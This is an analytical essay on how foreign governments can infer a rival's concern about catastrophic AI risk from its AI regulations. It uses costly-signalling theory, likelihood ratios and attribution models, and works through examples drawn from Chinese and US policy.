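# Mixed Motives Behind AI Regulation and What Foreign Observers Can Infer About Risk Concern

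## What a foreign government tries to learn from an AI rule

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency regulations, executive orders and licensing schemes. Some of these rules are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as terrorists building a biological weapon with a model's help, or loss of control, in which a system acts outside effective human oversight in a way that people cannot correct. Others limit political speech, protect customers, keep technology in national hands or shelter domestic companies from foreign ones, and many rules serve several of these purposes at once. Foreign governments study the rules because they are one of the few visible signs of what a rival government believes about AI. They would most like to find evidence of risk concern, which is a belief that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, held strongly enough that the government will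 make sacrifices to prevent one.

The belief matters because governments must now decide whether to slow AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models less quickly so that work on the risks can keep up. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Amodei also said "global pacing will require cooperation with China", while President Donald Trump objects that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States. A country that slows alone falls behind and may gain little safety, since a careless rival can still build the dangerous system, but if both slow, both gain time. Brundage made the same point about caution in general in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before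 the 2024 US election: "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so."

Game theorists describe the choice between racing and holding back with two sets of preferences, which *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) sets out for rival states in general. A government with "stag hunt" preferences would rather have both sides hold back than press on alone, while one with "prisoners' dilemma" preferences would rather press on alone. Both will race against a rival that races, so foreign observers cannot tell them apart during a race. Concern about risk makes stag hunt preferences more likely but does not guarantee them, because a government can fear catastrophe and still want to lead if it believes that it would be careful and its rival would not. Amodei combines the two attitudes, calling for a slowdown and for continued US limits on China's purchases of advanced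 chips.

Official talks have so far given each side little information about the other. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to exchange views on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a news flash from the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had started. But neither side agreed to slow anything down, as the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, pointed out after the summit in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP,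 2026), which also quotes Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sets a modest goal for such talks, which is for each side to see enough of what the other fears and is doing about it to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A signal is an observable act that changes what others believe about an actor's hidden beliefs or aims. States can use signals to reassure rivals. In Yoder's general account, a state does this by showing that its goals are compatible with its rival's; in the case of AI, it has to convince the rival that it will hold back if the rival does. But a government that has no fear of catastrophe and means to press on also wants to sound worried and willing to hold back, because it gains if its rival believes this and slows down.

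Scholars call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Much of the evidence about Chinese concern over AI risk is of this kind. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of extinction from AI, collects such evidence. It includes a speech of July 2026 in which Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Almost every entry is a speech, a declaration or a scientist's opinion, and none is a binding rule on companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, still counts diplomatic statements as evidence, though noisy, especially when officials keep stressing the same goals over time.

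A costly signal is one that an actor would find too costly to send if it lacked the belief or aim in question. In Yoder's formulation, a signal becomes more credible as its net cost to a dishonest sender rises. The cost to an honest sender may be high or zero.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can create such costs. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that would be costly to break later, typically in front of voters who would punish the breach. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how states could make their commitments believable. A leader sinks costs by taking a step that is costly at the outset, whatever happens afterwards, and Fearon's example is mobilising troops. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev,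 2005) objects that mobilisation does both, because it costs money regardless and also improves the odds in a war, which makes backing down less attractive.

A binding AI rule can also do both. Take a law that forbids developers to release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, until they have spent three months testing it for dangerous abilities. The state pays for examiners and its companies lose three months on each model, and neither the money nor the time can be recovered. To drop the requirement later, the government has to repeal the law in public or flout it, so it is to some degree committed. A worried government gets protection in return. An unworried one would bear the same losses and get nothing it values, so it is less likely to pass the law. Either government could give a speech about the same danger without losing anything. Observers therefore usually learn more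 from a binding rule than from a speech, though this argument holds only as far as the unworried government gets nothing it values from the rule.

Rules also differ in how tightly they bind a government. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required AI developers to give the government information about their safety measures. Brundage noted before the 2024 election that Trump intended to reverse the order, and Trump did so in January 2025. Fearon had warned, in a passage Yoder quotes, that long-term promises bind governments less than promises made in a crisis, because leaders and circumstances change.

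A government that has no AI rule may still be worried about AI. Yoder argues that reassuring other states tends to require a large sacrifice even from a state that is sincere. For example, a peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to every other state. A government that fears AI may decline to restrict its own companies because it is just as afraid of how a rival would use the delay.

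### Costly signals in AI policy

In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, the first systematic application of this theory to what states do about AI. Some months earlier, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had treated AI development as a system of signals, focusing mainly on companies' incentives. CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. Strictly, that definition fits tied hands and leaves out sunk costs, which the sender incurs whether or not it backs down, but the brief covers both.

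It also covers two more mechanisms from the work of the political scientist Kai Quek. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* summarises experiments in which each of the four mechanisms made a sender more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking the commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
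| Sunk costs | At the outset, whatever happens | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, with some of it recoverable through later conduct | Investment in more interpretable models |

The scheme includes domestic regulation in the form of licensing and registration. But CSET's three case studies deal with military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of AI that respects democratic values, and companies' releases of large language models. None is about a licensing rule as evidence of a government's fears. CSET came closer in December 2023, when its researcher Owen Daniels discussed Biden's executive order in an article on clear signals, announced in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023).

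CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that not all signals are intentional, and this applies directly to regulation. Legislators write AI rules mostly for companies and voters. That is somewhat reassuring to a foreign reader, since a rule written without foreigners in mind is hardly an attempt to deceive them. But the legislators also had no reason to make their reasoning clear to outsiders.

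Much of what scholars have added since is discouraging. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. That is a different promise from slowing down, but two of the problems they identify apply here too. They call the first the power shift problem. If deceiving a rival would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, an aggressive state will accept almost any sunk cost to look harmless until it has won. By the same logic, a government that expected to win the race during its rival's pause could accept some very expensive safety rules, so an observer has to weigh the cost of a rule against the value of winning, not against an ordinary budget. The second is the type shift problem, which arises because the people in office change and so do their views. A sincere signal of concern this year may not reflect the views of anyone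 in power three years from now. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a state would forfeit for breaking its word, though they concede that the sums might still be too small.

Yoder adds a difficulty he calls issue ambiguity, which comes closest to the problem with AI rules. A receiver often cannot tell which of a sender's goals an act serves. China's push for control in the South China Sea could come from an interest in natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares far more about some of these than others. Yoder compares the receiver to someone with one equation and two unknowns. The sender also has a reason to maintain the ambiguity, because it would like the receiver to attribute its cooperative acts to goals the receiver cares about.

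### Five purposes and the confound

AI rules serve five main purposes.

- Safety, in the sense of preventing catastrophe: California and New York require developers of frontier models to have binding safety frameworks, according to Caixin Global (2026).
- Content control, meaning rules on what AI systems may say, above all on politics: Chinese regulators assess models partly to ensure that their outputs fit socialist values, as a column in the Taipei Times (2024) describes.
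- Consumer protection: many US states, Caixin Global reports, regulate chatbots that minors use.
- Digital sovereignty, the aim of keeping data, infrastructure and key technology under national or regional control: China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI encourage home-grown chips and algorithms, and in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made domestic technological capacity part of his answer to AI risk, as SCSP recounts.
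- Industrial protection, the use of rules to favour home firms over foreign ones: Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips on grounds of national security, while Beijing, ABC News reports, accuses it of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

A single document can serve more than one of these purposes. China's rules on synthetic media, for example, protect both individuals and the state. They require providers to watermark AI-generated content and forbid content that violates people's "likeness rights" or harms the "nation's image" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

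A confound is another motive that could have produced the same rule, so the rule alone does not show concern about risk. China requires developers to file their systems and get approval before release. A government might well do that because it fears losing control of AI, or because it fears what a chatbot would tell people about its leaders. A government with the second motive also gains control over speech, which it values, so it gives up less on balance by adopting the rule, and the rule is weaker evidence that it is concerned about risk.

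China's 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms shows that a single rule can have many possible motives. The rule required companies to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Several Western news outlets speculated that it might have forced companies to hand over technical secrets. A CSET commentary replied that much of the filing was optional, multiple-choice or limited to 500 characters. It suggested that the rule might instead have been meant to tell companies which practices the government might punish next, respond to public demand for tighter regulation, leave regulators wide discretion, or show the world that China takes the harms of new technology seriously. The last motive would make it harder to infer concern from the rule, because a government can regulate to look concerned without being concerned.

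An observer therefore has to ask which motive drove the rule, and how much can be inferred from the rule if the motive remains unknown. An observer can answer either question without answering the other. If governments without risk concern seldom adopt a certain kind of rule, its adoption is evidence of concern even when the observer cannot see the government's internal records. And an observer who knew for certain that fear of catastrophe drove a rule would still not know whether the same government would hold back in an AI race.

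### Whose motive

"A government's motive" is shorthand, because agencies, legislators and leaders want different things and people outside government put pressure on them. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Carnegie, 2024) attributes China's early AI rules partly to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and companies' ideas. SCSP divides the Chinese bureaucracy roughly into a "control" side, with the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration, and a "speed" side, with the planning commission and the industry ministry, which wants fast adoption. A smaller community works on frontier risk and appears to have much less authority. SCSP acknowledges that the two sides overlap in practice; for example, the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content. Responsibility is also divided in the United States, where Asia Society's *A Pragmatic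 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine bodies with some stake in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

Talking about the motives behind a rule therefore requires a test that does not depend on knowing what any one person was thinking. A workable test is whether the rule would exist in its current form without a given motive. If it would not, that motive drives the rule.

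Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100. Forty legislators support it because they fear catastrophe, and another twenty because it would burden foreign competitors. The bill would fail if either group withdrew its support, so its passage depends on both motives, even if no legislator holds both. Now suppose that sixty support it to burden competitors and ten out of fear. The ten are sincere and may give the best speeches, but the bill would pass without them.

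The words "in this form" matter because a motive can explain one clause of a rule without explaining the whole rule. China would probably have required watermarks on synthetic media even if it had not cared about the nation's image, but its ban on harming that image would be hard to explain without that concern.

The test gives an odd answer when either motive alone would have been enough. If 55 legislators support a bill out of fear and 55 support it to help domestic firms, with ten holding both views, the bill would still pass if one motive disappeared, so by this definition neither motive drives it. This is the right answer for a foreign government that wants evidence of risk concern, because the same bill would have passed in a legislature with no such concern.

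## How a second motive weakens the evidence

Foreign observers who see a new AI rule need to compare how likely a government concerned about AI risk was to adopt it with how likely an unconcerned one was. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A motive unrelated to risk weakens the evidence because it gives unconcerned governments a reason to adopt the rule too. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for any real government.

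### The likelihood ratio

Suppose concern alone would lead a government to adopt a certain rule, such as a licence requirement for frontier models, with probability s. Other motives, such as content control or industrial protection, would lead it to adopt the same rule with probability q. Assume for now that concerned and unconcerned governments are equally likely to have these other motives.

An unconcerned government can adopt the rule only for other reasons, so it does so with probability q. A concerned government ends up without the rule only if neither concern nor the other motives produce it, and the probability of that is (1 − s)(1 − q). It therefore adopts the rule with probability 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q), and

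likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)] / q

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments, 300 are concerned about AI risk, so an observer who knows nothing else about a government should believe with probability 0.3 that it is concerned. Concern leads a concerned government to adopt the rule with probability s = 0.6, and any government that doesn't adopt it out of concern adopts it for other reasons with probability q = 0.3. Of the 300 concerned governments, 180 adopt the rule out of concern and 36 of the remaining 120 adopt it for other reasons, for a total of 216. Of the 700 unconcerned governments, 210 adopt it. Since 216 of the 426 adopters are concerned, an observer who sees a government adopt the rule should raise the probability that it is concerned from 0.30 to 0.51.

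The result depends heavily on q:

| q | Chance of the rule if concerned | Chance if unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.30 |

As q rises, concerned governments become more likely to have the rule, but the rule becomes weaker evidence of concern because the gap in likelihood between them and unconcerned governments narrows. Even if every concerned government were certain to adopt the rule, seeing it could not multiply the odds of concern by more than 1/q. If nine in ten unconcerned governments would adopt it, that limit is about 1.11.

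Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a Chinese licensing rule and still draw different conclusions. One thinks almost any leadership in Beijing would license chatbots to control what they say about politics, and so puts q close to 1. The other thinks Beijing could control speech with less burdensome tools, and so puts q much lower. They can identify this disagreement without deciding whether Chinese leaders sincerely fear AI.

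The absence of the rule is equally informative for any q below 1. A concerned government lacks the rule with probability (1 − s)(1 − q) and an unconcerned one with probability 1 − q, so the ratio is 1 − s, or 0.4 in this example. An observer's belief that the government is concerned therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.15. When q is 0.9, an observer learns almost nothing from seeing the rule and a good deal from not seeing it, but only 82 of the 1,000 governments lack it. When q is 1, every government has the rule.

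How much observers can infer from a missing rule thus depends on s. Yoder argues that even sincere states often find reassurance too burdensome, which would make s low. If s were 0.2, a missing rule would lower belief from 0.30 to 0.26.

### Discounting and augmentation

The psychologist Harold Kelley described the same logic in the early 1970s, in work on how people explain each other's behaviour. His discounting principle says that people give a cause less credit for an effect to the degree that other causes are present (Rosenfield and Stephan, 1977, *When discounting fails*). Under his augmenting principle, people give a cause more credit when it produces the effect despite other causes working against it, and the credit grows with the number of opposing causes.

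Augmentation is the reasoning behind costly signals. Suppose the licence requirement would hurt an industry the government badly wants to protect. This obstacle deters both kinds of government, but it deters unconcerned ones more. If it cuts s from 0.6 to 0.4 and q from 0.3 to 0.05, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.4 to 8.6, and an observer who sees the rule should raise the probability of concern from 0.30 to 0.79. If the obstacle had cut s to 0.1 instead, the ratio would be only 2.9. An obstacle strengthens the evidence a great deal only if a concerned government would usually adopt the rule despite it.

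Observers who learn of a second motive can easily lower their belief in concern too far. In the example with q at 0.3, an observer who sees the rule raises belief in concern from 0.30 to 0.51. Suppose a leaked memo then shows that the government wanted to control speech and would have adopted the rule for that reason alone. The rule is no longer evidence of concern, so belief should return to 0.30. It should not fall to zero, because officials who want to censor chatbots may also fear catastrophe. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, a review of research on such judgments, call a return to the starting point "explaining away" and a fall below it "discounting". A fall below it is justified if the two motives tend to exclude each other. An observer who concludes that a rule "is really about censorship" and therefore that the government does not fear AI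 is assuming that the motives exclude each other in this way.

Khemlani and Oppenheimer list four quantities that determine how much discounting is correct: how common the cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes vary together, and how many alternatives there are. The first two correspond to the 0.3 and the 0.6 in the example. The number of alternatives affects q. If three other motives could each produce the rule independently with probability 0.3, then q is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.31. China's 2022 requirement to file recommendation algorithms raises this problem. CSET's commentary listed several possible motives for it, and even if none of them is very likely, together they can make the rule weak evidence of concern about risk.

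Experiments suggest that people do this kind of reasoning unevenly. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1978) gave 165 people short descriptions of 24 everyday events, such as Susan giving $25 to a cancer research fund. Some participants read one possible reason, such as that someone close to Susan had recently died of cancer, and judged how likely it was to have contributed. Others also read a second possible reason, that Susan often gives money to charity. The second reason made no systematic difference, changing average judgments by less than 0.01. A third group was told that one reason had definitely contributed, and judged the other less likely in 44 of 48 comparisons, by 0.12 on average. Shaklee and Fischhoff concluded that people look for one sufficient cause and dismiss the rest once they find it.

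Observers who treated AI rules this way would pay too little attention to a second motive while it was only a possibility, and would rule out concern about risk too quickly once someone had confirmed that motive.

Rosenfield and Stephan found a different failure. They had 120 students read about the personality of a man called Bob and about the attitude to open hostility in an encounter group he was going to join. The students then watched a video in which he insulted another member. When both descriptions had led them to expect aggression, strong group approval should have made them attribute less of it to Bob's own nature, but it made no significant difference. After a follow-up in which other students received only one of the two descriptions, Rosenfield and Stephan concluded that people may discount only those causes about which they have no prior information. That could matter for specialists,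 who usually have a settled view of a rival's fears and other aims before a new rule appears. But these were students judging a stranger, and professional analysts may reason more carefully.

The way a question is asked can also create discounting. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite a criticism of studies that used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so that more credit for one meant less for the other. Many discounting effects disappeared when researchers used separate scales. Asking in a briefing whether a Chinese rule is "about safety or about censorship" has the same flaw. Asking for a separate estimate of each motive would be better.

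### Rules that share a confound

An observer who finds one rule unconvincing may look for more. If two rules had separate confounds, each with q at 0.3, and concern produced each rule independently with probability 0.6, the observer could multiply the two likelihood ratios of 2.4 to get 5.76. That would raise belief in concern from 0.30 to 0.71.

That calculation fails if the same motive lies behind both rules. Suppose that a government wants to control speech with probability 0.3, and that any government with this aim adopts both a licence requirement and a labelling requirement. An unconcerned government then has both rules with probability 0.3. A concerned government has both if it wants to control speech, or if it does not but its concern produces each rule, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.552. The likelihood ratio for the pair is 0.552 / 0.3, or 1.84, compared with 2.4 for a single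 rule. The observer's belief that the government is concerned should therefore be 0.44 after seeing both rules, lower than the 0.51 after seeing only one.

Finding the labelling requirement alongside the licence requirement weakens the evidence of concern, because an unconcerned government with the licence requirement must want to control speech and so is certain to have the labelling requirement too. A concerned government may instead have adopted the licence requirement out of fear, in which case it has the labelling requirement only some of the time. Adding a third rule of the same kind lowers the ratio to 1.50, and the ratio approaches 1 as the list grows.

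The ratio drops only if concern produces the rules one at a time. If a concerned government would adopt them as a package, the pair has the same ratio as one rule, 2.4, and the second rule adds no evidence. Either way, a long list of measures from one ministry with one obvious purpose is little more evidence than a single measure, and sometimes less.

The conclusion changes if the observer learns that the government has only the licence requirement. In this example the wish to control speech always produces both rules, so concern about risk is the only explanation left. Real governments carry out their aims less consistently, and a missing rule may just be late, so the inference would never be this certain. Still, an observer can learn more from which rules are missing than from how many there are.

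### Rules that vary in strictness

Governments choose how strict to make many AI rules, as well as whether to adopt them. A testing requirement can delay a model by a week or by a year, and a licence can cover every chatbot or only the most capable systems. The strictness a government chooses gives observers more evidence than the existence of the rule alone.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Bénabou and Tirole modelled how people judge good deeds that also bring the doer a reward. Each person in the model chooses how much to contribute to a cause, partly out of care for it, partly for the reward and partly for reputation. The model can be applied to AI rules by treating strictness as the contribution, risk concern as care for the cause, and a side benefit (a gain other than lower catastrophic risk) as the reward.

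A government in this position tightens the rule until one more step would cost more than it is worth. At that point, the cost of the last step equals the value the government places on preventing catastrophe, plus the value of the side benefit, plus any gain in reputation. If observers know the cost and the reputational gain, they can work out the sum of the other two values. They can't tell from this alone how much of that sum reflects concern about catastrophe and how much reflects the side benefit, which is Yoder's problem of one equation and two unknowns.

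Bénabou and Tirole solve it by assuming that observers begin with a best guess about each motive and a known degree of uncertainty around it, with both motives following a normal distribution. When a government is stricter than observers expected, they attribute part of the surprise to concern. If the motives are independent, that part is

weight on concern = 1 / (1 + y²θ²)

Here y is how much of the side benefit each step of strictness brings. The ratio θ is the observers' uncertainty about how much the government values the side benefit, divided by their uncertainty about how concerned it is about risk.

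| | y = 0.5 | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 (value of the side benefit almost known) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| θ = 1 (both motives equally uncertain) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| θ = 3 (value of the side benefit very uncertain) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Suppose the last step of strictness cost a government 10 units. Observers had expected concern to account for 2 units, the side benefit for 3 and reputation for none, so the total is 5 more than they expected. If they know the side benefit is worth exactly 3, they attribute all 5 extra units to concern and raise their estimate of it from 2 to 7, which is the same as subtracting the side benefit from the total. If they are as unsure about the side benefit as about concern (y = 1), they attribute half of the extra units to concern and raise their estimate to 4.5. If they are three times as unsure about the side benefit as about concern,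 they raise it only to 2.5 and learn very little.

Even a large side benefit need not weaken the evidence much if observers know its value, because they can subtract it. If they don't know its value, the evidence is harder to interpret, especially when the benefit is large. Bénabou and Tirole use this result to explain why charities thank donors with mugs and umbrellas. Nearly everyone places about the same low value on a mug, so nobody suspects a donor of giving $100 to get one.

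For AI rules, the distinction means that observers should ask how well they can estimate a side benefit before they ask how big it is. Trade figures may give a fair idea of how much domestic firms earn from a licence requirement, but not of how much the leadership cares about those earnings, which also affects the calculation. The value that a government places on quiet politics is even harder to estimate from outside. These estimates also assume that observers know how much a strict rule burdens the country that adopts it. If a foreign government misjudges how much a testing requirement slows down another country's companies, it will have the wrong total to divide between the motives.

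Subtraction does not work for a rule that a government can only adopt or reject. Suppose that governments' concern is spread evenly between 0 and 10, that the rule costs 8, and that governments ignore their reputations. With no side benefit, only governments with concern above 8 adopt the rule, and their average concern is 9. If everyone knows that the rule also brings a benefit worth exactly 5, governments with concern above 3 adopt it, and their average is 6.5. If the benefit is worth 8 or more, all governments adopt it, and their average is 5. Knowing the exact value of the benefit does not help the observer distinguish very worried adopters from less worried ones, because they all do the same thing. In the last case, where q = 1, adoption is no evidence of concern. If the rule could vary in strictness, any strictness beyond the level expected from the same benefit would still be evidence.

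In that example, a missing rule is stronger evidence of low concern when the side benefit is larger. Governments without the rule have an average concern of 4 when there is no side benefit and 1.5 when it is worth 5, because in the second case they rejected the rule even though it would have been only a small burden. In the likelihood-ratio model, a missing rule was equally strong evidence whatever the size of the side benefit. The results differ because the motives add up in this example, so mild concern and a modest side benefit can together produce a rule that neither would have produced alone. In the earlier model, each motive either produced the rule by itself or did not.

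Bénabou and Tirole also analyse a case that corresponds to the earlier model, in which hidden circumstances force some people to contribute. Contributors then get less credit, since observers cannot tell which of them had a choice, but the stigma of not contributing stays the same. If hidden obstacles instead prevent some people from contributing, contributors get as much credit as before, but the stigma of not contributing shrinks. A deadlocked legislature is such an obstacle. If deadlock blocks the rule half the time, whether or not the government is concerned, and q is 0.3, seeing the rule still has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, but the ratio for a missing rule rises from 0.4 to 0.75. Observers should therefore read less into the absence of a law in a country where few laws of any kind get through.

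People seem to expect others to discount their motives. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52 percent of the women agreed. When the researchers offered about $7, 30 percent did, and when the women could pass the fee on to a charity, 53 percent did. Men's willingness changed much less, from 28 percent without payment to 37 percent with it and 33 percent with the charity option. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women cared more about appearing generous and that the option to give the money away restored the meaning of the gift. The experiment did not measure how observers judged the participants, so this explanation remains an interpretation, but it fits the idea that people with mixed motives can show the better one by giving up the reward.

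### When a rule counts against concern

In both models so far, concern is independent of the other motives, but this may not be true in practice. Governments that dismiss catastrophic risk may also be the ones that see AI mainly as an industrial contest, and they would be especially keen on licences that keep foreign firms out.

Let c be the probability that other motives produce the rule in a concerned government, and u the probability that they do so in an unconcerned one. The likelihood ratio becomes

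[1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)] / u

With s at 0.6, c at 0.2 and u at 0.8, a concerned government adopts the rule with probability 0.68 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.8, a ratio of 0.85. An observer who sees the rule should therefore slightly lower their belief that the government is concerned, from 0.30 to 0.27, even though concern makes any given government more likely to adopt the rule. The absence of a rule would be mild evidence of concern, with a ratio of 1.6.

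A reversal like this requires a strong association. In the example, the rule counts against concern only if u exceeds 0.68, more than three times c. If u were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.36 and the rule would still be weak evidence of concern. The association can also run the other way, since a leadership that worries about control in general might want both to censor chatbots and to keep AI systems under human oversight. If u is 0.2, raising c from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the ratio from 3.4 to 4.6, because the wish to censor is then also a sign of concern.

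For rules that vary in strictness, Bénabou and Tirole give a more general weight, which allows the two motives to be correlated. With r as the correlation, between −1 and 1, it is

(1 + ryθ) / (1 + 2ryθ + y²θ²)

The weight is zero when ryθ equals −1 and negative when ryθ is lower. If the correlation is −0.5 and observers are equally unsure about both motives, stricter regulation counts as evidence against concern once y exceeds 2. If the side benefit is small, stricter regulation still counts as evidence of concern, whatever the correlation, unless the benefit's value is very uncertain.

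The exact conditions for the two kinds of rule are as follows.

| Effect on the evidence | Yes-or-no rule | Rule that varies in strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened: observers still learn something about concern, but less | Unconcerned governments adopt it sometimes, but less often than concerned ones: u is above 0 and below 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c) | With independent motives, whenever the side benefit matters and its value is uncertain: y and θ are both above 0 |
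| Destroyed: observers learn nothing | Both kinds of government adopt it equally often: u equals 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c), as when other motives always produce the rule or concern never does and c equals u | ryθ equals −1; with independent motives the weight only approaches zero as yθ grows |
| Reversed: the rule counts against concern | Unconcerned governments adopt it more often: u is above 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c) | ryθ is below −1 |

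Motives that are independent of a government's concern about risk can weaken or eliminate a safety rule's value as evidence of that concern, but they cannot make the rule evidence against it. An analyst needs some reason to believe that the rule's other purposes are much more common among governments that don't take the risk seriously before treating the rule as a sign that a government is one of them.

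Bénabou and Tirole describe another reversal, this time in how much observers think a person wants the reward. Someone who does a good deed at a loss appears indifferent to money, but may appear greedy if the same deed earns a small profit. A rule whose side benefits exceed its cost could likewise make its author look eager for those benefits.

### Rules made to be seen

A government's desire to look responsible can also confound the evidence, as CSET's commentary on the 2022 algorithm rule suggested. Observers could allow for this motive, as they would for any other known benefit, if all governments shared it equally, but not if some care much more than others and outsiders do not know which.

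Publicity weakens the evidence further. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, when people differ in how much they care about their image, making a good deed more visible makes it a less reliable sign of good motives, because differences in vanity then explain more of the variation in behaviour. If visibility is already high and people's image concerns differ only in how much they want to look public-spirited, multiplying visibility by eight cuts the weight observers put on the deed to about a quarter of what it was, so the total pull of reputation on behaviour only doubles. The same limit could apply when governments praise each other's AI rules at summits.

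Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, reach a similar result in a more general model. Each person has two hidden traits. Their natural action is what they would do if no one drew conclusions from it, and their gaming ability is how easily they can do more than that to impress observers. Observers see only the action, and a high one may come from either trait. When more depends on the impression, people with high gaming ability raise their actions the most, so observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. For example, if nothing depends on a school test, the scores mostly reflect what pupils know, but if university admission depends on it, they also reflect who could pay for a tutor.

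In AI regulation, a government's natural action is how strictly it would regulate if no foreigners were watching. Its gaming ability is how easily it can tighten rules for show, perhaps because its companies can absorb the burden or its regulators can choose not to enforce the rules. If a foreign government responds to strict rules abroad by slowing its own AI development, it gives every rival a reason to adopt such rules, whether or not the rival is concerned about risk, and so its own response becomes one of the confounds.

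*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a follow-up paper, examines how strongly an observer should react to strictness when it knows this. In the model, strictness equals natural strictness plus a term that grows with gaming ability and the strength of the observer's reaction. The paper's worked example assumes that natural strictness and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The errors in the table are calculated from the paper's formula, on a scale where an observer who ignores strictness has an error of 1.

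| How the observer reacts | Strength of reaction | Share of variation in strictness that reflects natural inclination | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores strictness | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Takes strictness at face value | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Adjusts until the reaction fits the evidence it produces | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to a weaker reaction | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

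An observer who takes rules at face value does no better here than one who ignores them. The best approach is to commit in advance to reacting less than the evidence seems to justify, because a muted reaction gives rivals less reason to adopt rules for appearance. This commitment is hard to keep because, once the rival has adopted its rule, the evidence would justify a reaction of 0.74, and the observer is tempted to react that strongly. A foreign ministry would also struggle to explain why it was deliberately underrating good news.

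Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming has no value to the observer, as when a website stuffs its pages with keywords to rise in search results. That assumption only partly fits AI rules. A testing requirement that a government adopts for show still forces companies to test if regulators enforce it, and a foreign government may care about the tests as well as the beliefs behind them. The model also depends on differences in governments' gaming ability. If all governments could tighten rules for show equally easily, observers could work out how much each had added and subtract it.

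*Muddled Information* also points out that an action can become less informative to its existing observers when new ones start to watch, because the people who take it have more to gain from impressing someone. AI rules have quickly attracted new observers. Officials who write a licensing rule only for domestic companies have no reason to mislead foreigners. Once foreign governments announce that they will treat such rules as evidence of concern about catastrophe, officials have a reason to write the next rule with them in mind, and both the foreign governments and the domestic companies may learn less from it.

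## Content control and loss of control in Chinese AI rules

Chinese regulators have issued binding AI rules since 2022, and official Chinese documents now include warnings that AI could escape human control. Analysts of China disagree mainly about q, the chance that a government with no fear of catastrophe would have produced the same documents for other reasons, above all to control political speech. That chance is very high for some documents and lower for others. The documents range in legal force from statutes with fines to magazine articles.

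### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, in the sense of freedom from accidents, and security, in the sense of protection from enemies. Both translations appear on the cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The word is translated as "safety" in the framework's title and as "security" in the names of the committee and the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service.

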